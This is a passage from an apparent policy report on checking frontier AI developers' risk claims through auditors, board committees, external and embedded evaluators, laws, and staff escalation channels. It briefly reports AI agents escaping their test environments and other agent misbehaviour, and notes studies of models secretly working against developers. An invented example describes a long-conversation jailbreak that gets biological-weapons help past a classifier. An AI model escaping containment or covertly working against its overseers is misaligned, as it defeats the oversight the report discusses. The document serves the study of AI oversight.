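A developer could do the same. Suppose the cost of checking a model is equivalent to a loss of 0.04 for the executive. The company sets standard safeguards of 0.8 and checks only teams that claim a risk below 0.6 and ask for lighter safeguards. If the claim is true, the company matches the safeguards to the risk. Otherwise it applies the standard, so a team gains nothing from a false claim. The company checks 60% of models, which adds 0.024 to the average loss. Imprecise safeguards for the other 40% add 0.4³/12, or about 0.005. The total of 0.029 is lower than the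 loss from checking every model (0.04) or none (0.083).

A developer should therefore check the claims that benefit whoever makes them, such as a product team's reassurances or a company's public statement that its risks are low. The calculation assumes that a check reveals the truth, which is reasonable for a filter's log but much less so for expert opinion about a rare harm.

### Internal auditors and board committees

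Five kinds of checker could do this work. The table starts with those closest to the safety team.

| Checker | What it sees | Who selects and pays it | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Company records and staff | The company | Not usually |
| Board committee | Mainly what executives present | The board selects it, the company pays | Yes, if it has that power |
| Contracted reviewer | A report and some supporting evidence | Usually the company selects it, and may pay | No |
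| Evaluator working inside the company | Internal systems and staff, within agreed limits | The company selects it, and either may pay | No |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | The government | Yes, where the law allows |

Internal auditors are employees who check whether their colleagues follow the company's rules. They are more independent if they report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. They do best with factual questions. For example, an auditor who sampled the traffic on Anthropic's contractor platforms could have discovered long before the company did that the biological filters weren't running.

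Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it carries out its RSP. About once a year, it also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This yearly review doesn't assess substance, so the company could pass it with a Risk Report that was poorly argued but reached the right people on time.

A board committee can have more power. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with any safety concerns.

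However, the company's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, so the people the committee might overrule choose much of what it hears. The committee also meets regularly with representatives of the safety and security teams, so it has another way to learn about doubts.

Its members also have a legal reason to use their power. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring, considers the most important to be that directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. A director therefore shouldn't approve a risky launch for the revenue, but this duty helps only if the directors learn of the risk.

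### External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic describes outside review of its Risk Reports as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, it must obtain a full review when two conditions hold:

- The report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The model would have to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI would have to have plausibly caused much of a doubling in the pace of progress.
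- The redactions are so extensive that someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make this finding.

GovAI considers these conditions narrow. They also differ from those that would follow from Townsend's model, because they trigger outside review when a company has already admitted that its AI model is highly capable. A company that wants to protect a launch gains more from claiming that its AI model is below the threshold, and that claim triggers no review. Anthropic could reply that errors do the most harm once an AI model has crossed the threshold.

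The Trust can partly correct this. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewer. The Trust could therefore have a reassuring report reviewed. But it can also ask for the review to be private, and the public might then learn nothing.

The rules give reviewers generous access to the report, with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers comment on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, including whether a redaction hides something material to a disagreement. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise criticise the company freely.

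The timing is less helpful. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. It then asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers might therefore publish five weeks after the board receives the report, when the decision is more than five weeks old. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

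### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic has also invited reviews that its policy didn't require. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%.

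METR also thought the survey might have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for deciding whether a higher safety level applied, and labelled a table in it as capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave answers above the lowest. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

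METR could check some of this. It saw the survey questions, an internal critique of the report and some of Anthropic's data on whether AI was speeding up its research. It also drew on written answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. It found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard in the follow-up conversations, but it received only summaries of them.

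The review found one clear error. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also disputed Anthropic's reasoning, arguing that ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and finished two versions of its review in April. One covered the report as it stood, and the other assumed Anthropic would make the corrections METR expected. In the updated version, METR dropped its objection about the missing answer and one minor objection. It still considered the evidence in the report inadequate.

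Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. The review led to a more accurate report but gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw the model. The review came about three months after the model's release, so it could not have informed the decision to release it.

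Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it made no redactions. It kept the same right over a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which used only the internal version of the August report. METR's conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's check before publication. But reviewers who hope to publish may soften their criticism in advance, so a company with a veto might never need to use it.

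### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to bring *embedded evaluators* into Anthropic. These are outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can watch a training run or question a researcher, so they may find problems that nobody put in a report.

The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said outsiders should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October because they feared trade secrets would leak. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic said this did not describe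 all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic's first choice, Faculty, also raised a conflict of interest. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic agreed to pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess.

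METR got much better terms. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the employees can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of a model's architecture.

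METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees. Anthropic is building a system with three tiers of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without approval but see less. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

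OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi describes their scope:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of how well trained models behave.
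- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. METR had also asked to examine internal incidents, which the agreement doesn't cover. METR can choose its own priorities within the selected training run, but it couldn't follow a lead outside that run, such as one about a disputed launch decision.

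Under its contract with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that there was something to confirm, though not why OpenAI refused.

### Pledges and legal duties

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Their pledges included working with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these steps as voluntary. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, so a company can apparently meet the pledge with a few short projects whose scope requires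 its agreement.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its model is FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body in July.

TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes his version. Developers would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

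The comparison with FINRA overlooks the American law that requires most stockbrokers to join it, so a broker who dislikes its rules can't simply leave. Without a similar law, a standards body for AI would depend on developers choosing to stay when it criticised them.

A government agency might use its power for political ends. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The risk of political misuse is a good reason to keep the testers independent of politicians, but somebody still needs the power to act on a failed test.

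State legislators have tried to give outside auditing a legal basis through Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. An early version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

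Some duties already bind developers, but few of them require an outside check:

| Source of the duty | What it provides for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate a powerful general-purpose model and have its provider restrict or withdraw it | Yes, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
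| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish a safety framework | From 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Developers work with an outside auditor or evaluator | No |
| Anthropic's RSP | Outside review of some Risk Reports | No, and Anthropic can amend it |

The Commission's power is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on the developer's consent. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also commit to independent evaluation of their riskiest models. They can skip it if a model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator.

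SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they must disclose how much they used one. Readers can therefore hold it against a company if it didn't use one, but they can't tell from the disclosure whether an evaluator had enough access to find anything.

### Reviewers who need the company's goodwill

An outside reviewer can be less independent than it appears, because the developer usually decides who does the review, what they see and whether to invite them back. A reviewer that is too critical may lose access to the next model, and without that access it can't do most of its job.

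How evaluators are paid adds to the problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators still lack a viable business model. Money from developers might make them too lenient, as money from factories apparently did with environmental auditors in Gujarat, who reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them. Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports exclude reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on developers. Anthropic has also discussed embedding non-profits that would cover their own costs.

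Independent funding doesn't guarantee that a reviewer can publish its evidence. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and could share its main conclusions freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

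McCandlish's reason is plausible, but it means the public now has to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's. METR reduced the problem by listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers at least know where the gaps are, and a second evaluator with the same access could look at the redacted evidence and say whether it agrees.

Reviewers can also keep their tests secret from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a secure testing method in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. If a developer can't see the prompts, it can't train its model to answer them, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust the developer as much.

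### Too few qualified people

Few people can do this work, and many of them belong to the same organisations. Within a few months in 2026, METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report, measured the pace of Anthropic's research, and agreed to examine OpenAI's largest training run. If METR has a blind spot, it could affect what the public believes about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

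Even METR doesn't cover every field. When it reviewed the February report, it didn't closely investigate whether automated AI research would come before other dangerous kinds of automation, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. According to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them. He says six people with an employee's access to documents will spend most of their time keeping up with those documents.

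He is probably right that outsiders can't audit the whole company, but they don't have to. A small team could check a few claims, chosen at random or because they matter most to the next launch. The chance of a check can keep managers honest throughout a report if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. If a manager gains 1 from understating a risk and loses 20 if an evaluator exposes it, the manager will report honestly as long as the chance of exposure is above 5%. Like a team's reputation for honesty, this works only for claims that somebody can check.

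Better access for outsiders can't fully make up for weak testing methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem grows as systems become more complex. An outsider who runs the safety team's flawed tests may reach the same wrong conclusion and make people more confident in it.

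### Disagreements that survive full access

METR's study of Anthropic's research also shows how people can disagree after seeing the same data. The RSP's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own index of test scores suggested its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, included values above and below a doubling.

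METR also warned that progress in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger. The index might exaggerate progress too, because it covers tasks that are easy to mark. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

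Well-informed people have interpreted these results differently. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risks but finds it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

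If Anthropic agrees with Cotra, it will have to obtain an external review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. If it disagrees, outside review stays optional unless the Trust asks for it. Anthropic could instead let the Trust or an outside reviewer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. They would have to work with the same uncertain numbers, but they would have less to lose from concluding that it has.

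## The view that staff need protected ways to escalate and dissent

Evaluators working inside a company and its chief executive both learn much of what they know from employees. If an employee keeps quiet about a doubt, or a manager doesn't pass it on, vetoes, safety cases and outside reviews are all based on incomplete evidence. Some people therefore want anyone who doubts a risk assessment to be able to raise the doubt without going through their own managers, and to be protected from punishment for doing so. These protections are compatible with any view about who should make the final decision.

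### Why a warning may not reach the top

A warning normally passes through several managers, and each may have a reason to stop it. A team leader might think the red-teamer who raised it is wrong, or might already have told their own boss that the safeguards were ready. Even if three managers in a chain each pass on 80% of the unwelcome warnings they receive, only about half reach the chief executive (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

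A second route that works 60% of the time would raise this to about 80%, as long as the two routes fail for different reasons. If employees fear losing their jobs, both routes fail because nobody uses either.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for such protections in a 2024 open letter, which Sherry describes in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. They asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. They also asked companies to let former staff criticise them and not to retaliate against anyone who went public after the official channels had failed. At the time, employees who spoke out risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

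A warning can also reach executives without preventing the harm. OpenAI staff raised concerns about security and monitoring before agents escaped their test environments, according to a New York Times report cited in Pragya's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*.

### The parts of an escalation rule

An escalation rule sets out who may interrupt the normal process and what happens next. The following invented case shows why the details matter.

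Two days before a launch, a red-teamer finds a weakness in a classifier meant to block help with biological weapons. When she spreads a request over a long conversation, the model answers it in 6 of 40 attempts. Her manager thinks the answers are too muddled to help anyone. The executives have already received the report describing the classifier as robust.

| Part of the rule | A version that fails her | A version that helps her |
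|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Someone has broken company policy | A tester can reproduce a failure that the launch documents don't mention |
| Who receives the concern? | Her manager | An officer outside the launch team who can order a delay |
| How soon must they answer? | "Promptly" | Within 24 hours, in writing |
| Does work stop meanwhile? | No | The launch waits, but other work continues |
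| What does the company record? | The final decision | Her evidence, the answer, the reasons and who gave them |
| Who hears an appeal? | The executive who wants the launch | A director on the board's safety committee |

The trigger matters a lot because nobody has broken a rule. Her manager looked at the same evidence and reached a different conclusion, as usually happens when an assessment can't be verified. Under the better rule, she writes to the officer at noon on Tuesday. By noon on Wednesday, another tester has repeated the attack and a biologist has read the six answers. If the biologist considers them useless, the launch can go ahead on Thursday. If the first tester still disagrees, a director has that afternoon to hear both sides.

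Whether the launch should wait depends on what a delay costs. Suppose a day's delay costs 1, launching with a broken classifier does harm worth 50, and a day of checking finds a real fault 80% of the time. If *p* is the probability that she is right, waiting is worthwhile when

0.8 × *p* × 50 > 1

so *p* has to be above 2.5%. A manager who is 90% sure that she is wrong should still wait.

If the first day of checking finds nothing, that 10% chance falls to about 2%. Suppose a second day would find only a tenth of the faults the first day missed. Waiting again would then make sense only if the chance that she is right were above 20%, so the launch should go ahead. The rule therefore needs a time limit as well as a pause.

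### Company channels at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can use the policy to report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how the company is implementing it. OpenAI also has a fast-track procedure for rapidly developing risks of severe harm. The SAG considers the report urgently, and its chair coordinates the immediate response with leadership.

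Anthropic set out its channel for reporting noncompliance in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to one or more directors if the report is about the officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the current governance commitments as similar to the previous ones.

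| Part | OpenAI: Raising Concerns Policy | OpenAI: fast track | Anthropic: noncompliance channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A possible breach of the framework, or a concern about its implementation | A rapidly developing risk of severe harm | A possible breach of the RSP |
| Recipient | Designated company channels | The SAG | The officer, or directors if the report concerns the officer |
| Deadline | None in the framework | "Urgent", with no fixed time | None in the RSP |
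| Automatic pause | No | No | No |
| Follow-up | OpenAI tracks and investigates reports | The SAG chair works with leadership | Anthropic tracks and investigates reports, and the officer updates the board |

The red-teamer in the example could have trouble with any of these. At Anthropic, she would have to present her disagreement as a breach of policy. At OpenAI, she could more easily call it a concern about implementation, but the investigation might finish after the launch. The fast track is quick enough, but the framework doesn't give her the right to start it herself.

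Anonymity may not help her much either. If only three people tested the classifier, her manager can probably guess who complained. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders". Such logs could help catch a saboteur, but a manager could also use them to find out who opened a particular test result the night before an anonymous report. A company that wants both central logs and anonymous reporting needs to keep managers from searching the logs to identify who made a report.

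### What the law protects

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering her situation. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law.

| Law | Who it protects | What counts as a protected report | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 |
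| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody specifically | It doesn't define one | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and some independent contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Already in force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | A suspected breach of the AI Act | Since 2 August 2026 for these breaches |

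SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists but doesn't have to prove it.

The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Her conversation with her manager could therefore count as a protected report. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, although other laws may protect some disclosures to them.

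Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Monthly updates are much better than silence, but the first might arrive four weeks after the launch. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

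The European directive covers more people and sometimes protects going public, for example when there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Organisations generally have seven days to acknowledge an internal report and up to three more months to give feedback. However, the report has to concern a breach of the law, and a questionable but permitted judgement about a classifier might not be one. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries, so an employee in San Francisco may struggle to rely on it.

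### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and had campaigned inside the company to preserve staff's ability to monitor how models reason.

The investigation began after a September article about Astra, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The article described a design that improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible, and OpenAI wanted to find the article's source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI called the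 three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

Each of the three has given a different account of the stated reason:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models.
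- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denies sharing intellectual property.
- Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access for work, and says she couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

The researchers deny leaking the information about Astra. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they say they discussed their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. Wang also says she notified an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email.

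OpenAI says it fired the researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. In a public statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. It told NPR that the violations were repeated and went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not publicly identified the information involved and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

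Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak because people also use them for ordinary security, though the deleted messages might have cleared the sender. OpenAI may have had a good reason to dismiss people who had also raised concerns, and privacy is a legitimate reason not to publish it. But if the researchers' account is accurate, the company refused to tell even them the reason, and privacy doesn't explain that.

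Other employees may become more cautious whichever account is true, because they don't know which contacts are allowed. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, describes the letter's request for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations as an important early test of OpenAI's response. Such rules would be useful even if every dismissal was justified.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI responded, in the statement carried by Financial Express, that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them. Wang also worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A contract with an evaluator doesn't remove that fear, and even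 an evaluator with good access may need an employee's help to know which questions to ask.

### David Robinson's argument about culture

Two days after the dismissals, *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". During his three and a half years at the company, Robinson led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches.

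Robinson objects to *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. He argues, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him tracing the practice to a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems when they arise.

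In longer extracts published by thezvi, Robinson writes that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to use this expertise. He also wants new science, developed before companies build more capable models, to ensure that those models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on an escalation rule. Requiring an officer to answer the red-teamer within 24 hours doesn't make the officer curious. An officer who expects every problem to have an easy fix may read the red-teamer's six transcripts, suggest a small change to the classifier and approve the launch. Robinson calls for looking deeper than rules, and Thezvi goes further, arguing that people determined to game any set of rules will find a way.

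Still, industries with strong safety cultures also have rules that help people speak up. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and reporting promptly can spare them a penalty for an unintentional violation. Pilots don't have to trust their airline's culture to use the system. Robinson himself believes stronger incentives for safety will have to come from outside the companies, which probably means laws, customers or insurers.

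He cites the Hugging Face attack and later misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents as evidence. These incidents show that the company's precautions failed, but not how much culture was to blame, as opposed to weak technology or bad rules. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed with the core of the criticism, that professional safety engineering from other fields was not well enough established.

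Robinson considered staying to press for change but thought it nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. His resignation attracted much more attention than an internal memo would have, but OpenAI lost an experienced critic who could have objected to the next safety report before publication.

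### False alarms, leaks and delayed doubts

A rule that lets many people pause a launch will produce false alarms. Suppose staff use it 30 times a year, each concern delays a launch by a day, and only one concern is real. With the earlier figures, the company loses 30 to delays and avoids an expected harm of 0.8 × 50 = 40. If staff raise 60 concerns and still only one is real, the company loses 60 for the same benefit, so the rule isn't worth it.

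The company could reserve automatic pauses for failures that a second tester can reproduce, and answer other doubts without stopping the launch. It shouldn't punish people whose concerns turn out to be wrong. In the example, a concern with a 10% chance of being right justified a day's delay, so reporting such concerns would be a good decision even though nine out of ten would be false alarms. Protection from dismissal won't be enough if managers can quietly give these people worse projects or smaller pay rises.

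Leaks are a harder problem. A red-teamer's evidence may include a working jailbreak or details of a model that competitors would like to copy. Anthropic withholds model architectures even from the METR staff who work inside the company, because it thinks the risk of a leak is high. A company can reasonably restrict who employees can send such material to.

This makes it more important to have a trusted recipient. If the red-teamer can take the full evidence to a director or a government office that can receive secrets, she has less reason to send it to a friend at a non-profit. If the company restricts outside contact without offering such a route, she has to rely on managers who may have ignored her.

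Formal channels can also discourage ordinary conversation. Without a formal channel, the red-teamer might have mentioned an odd result over lunch a month before the launch. Once she knows that a formal report will stop work and create a permanent record, she may wait until she has 40 attempts and a polished explanation. Her manager may also assume that any doubt she hasn't filed can't be serious. The company then hears about problems later than it would have without the rule.

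One remedy is to ask for doubts early and assign someone to raise them. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases does this for training runs by including a written dissent. An employee whose job is to look for flaws in the argument doesn't have to decide whether a half-formed worry is worth risking a friendship.

### When the prospect of resistance improves decisions

An executive may pay more attention to the evidence if staff are likely to resist a bad decision. Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar modeled this in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), with one person choosing a project and another carrying it out. If the two want different things, the one carrying it out may work less hard, but the one choosing has more reason to choose well.

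Here is a simplified version. A safeguard is sound half the time. Launching is right if it is sound, and delaying to rebuild it is right if it isn't. The executive has evidence that is correct 70% of the time, while staff see only the executive's choice. The plan succeeds if it is the right one and staff carry it out well, which they do with probability *e*, at a cost to themselves of *e*². If they think the plan is right with probability *π* and would gain *g* from its success, they maximise

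*πge* − *e*²

which gives *e* = *πg*/2.

The executive gains 2 from a successful launch and only 1 from a successful delay. If staff have the same preferences, the executive launches whatever the evidence. Staff know this, so a launch tells them nothing about the safeguard, and they choose *e* = 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.5. Even when the evidence favours a delay, the executive's expected gains are

- 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.30 from launching
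- 0.7 × 0.35 × 1 = 0.245 from delaying

The launch is right half the time, so the company succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If staff instead gain 2 from a successful delay and 1 from a successful launch, they put more effort into a delay. When they expect the executive to follow the evidence, *e* is 0.7 for a delay and 0.35 for a launch. If the evidence favours a delay, the executive now gets

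- 0.3 × 0.35 × 2 = 0.21 from launching
- 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.49 from delaying

If the evidence favours a launch, the same calculation gives 0.49 for launching and 0.21 for delaying. The executive therefore follows the evidence, and the company's chance of success rises to 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.35)/2, or about 0.37. Staff also work harder on a delay than they would if they thought the executive had chosen it on a whim.

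The executive's own expected gain falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. An executive might therefore prefer to hire agreeable people, while a board that cares about the company's overall success should want some who disagree.

Dissent is most useful when the evidence is informative but weak enough for an executive to ignore, as evidence about a new model's dangers often is. If the evidence is correct less than about 58% of the time, the loss of effort on launches outweighs the benefit of choosing better plans. If it is correct more than 80% of the time, the executive can follow it even with like-minded staff, so dissent adds nothing.

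The resistance also has to be predictable. If the executive learns only after the announcement that engineers dislike the launch, the engineers' reluctance reduces their effort without improving the decision. A company can benefit more from resistance if it records objections before it decides and doesn't dismiss the people who make them.

The model applies best to engineers, because the executive still needs their work after the decision. A red-teamer has usually finished testing by launch week and has little left to withhold. The right to delay a launch by 24 hours would give her some of the influence engineers already have.

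## Whether incentives change what assessors report

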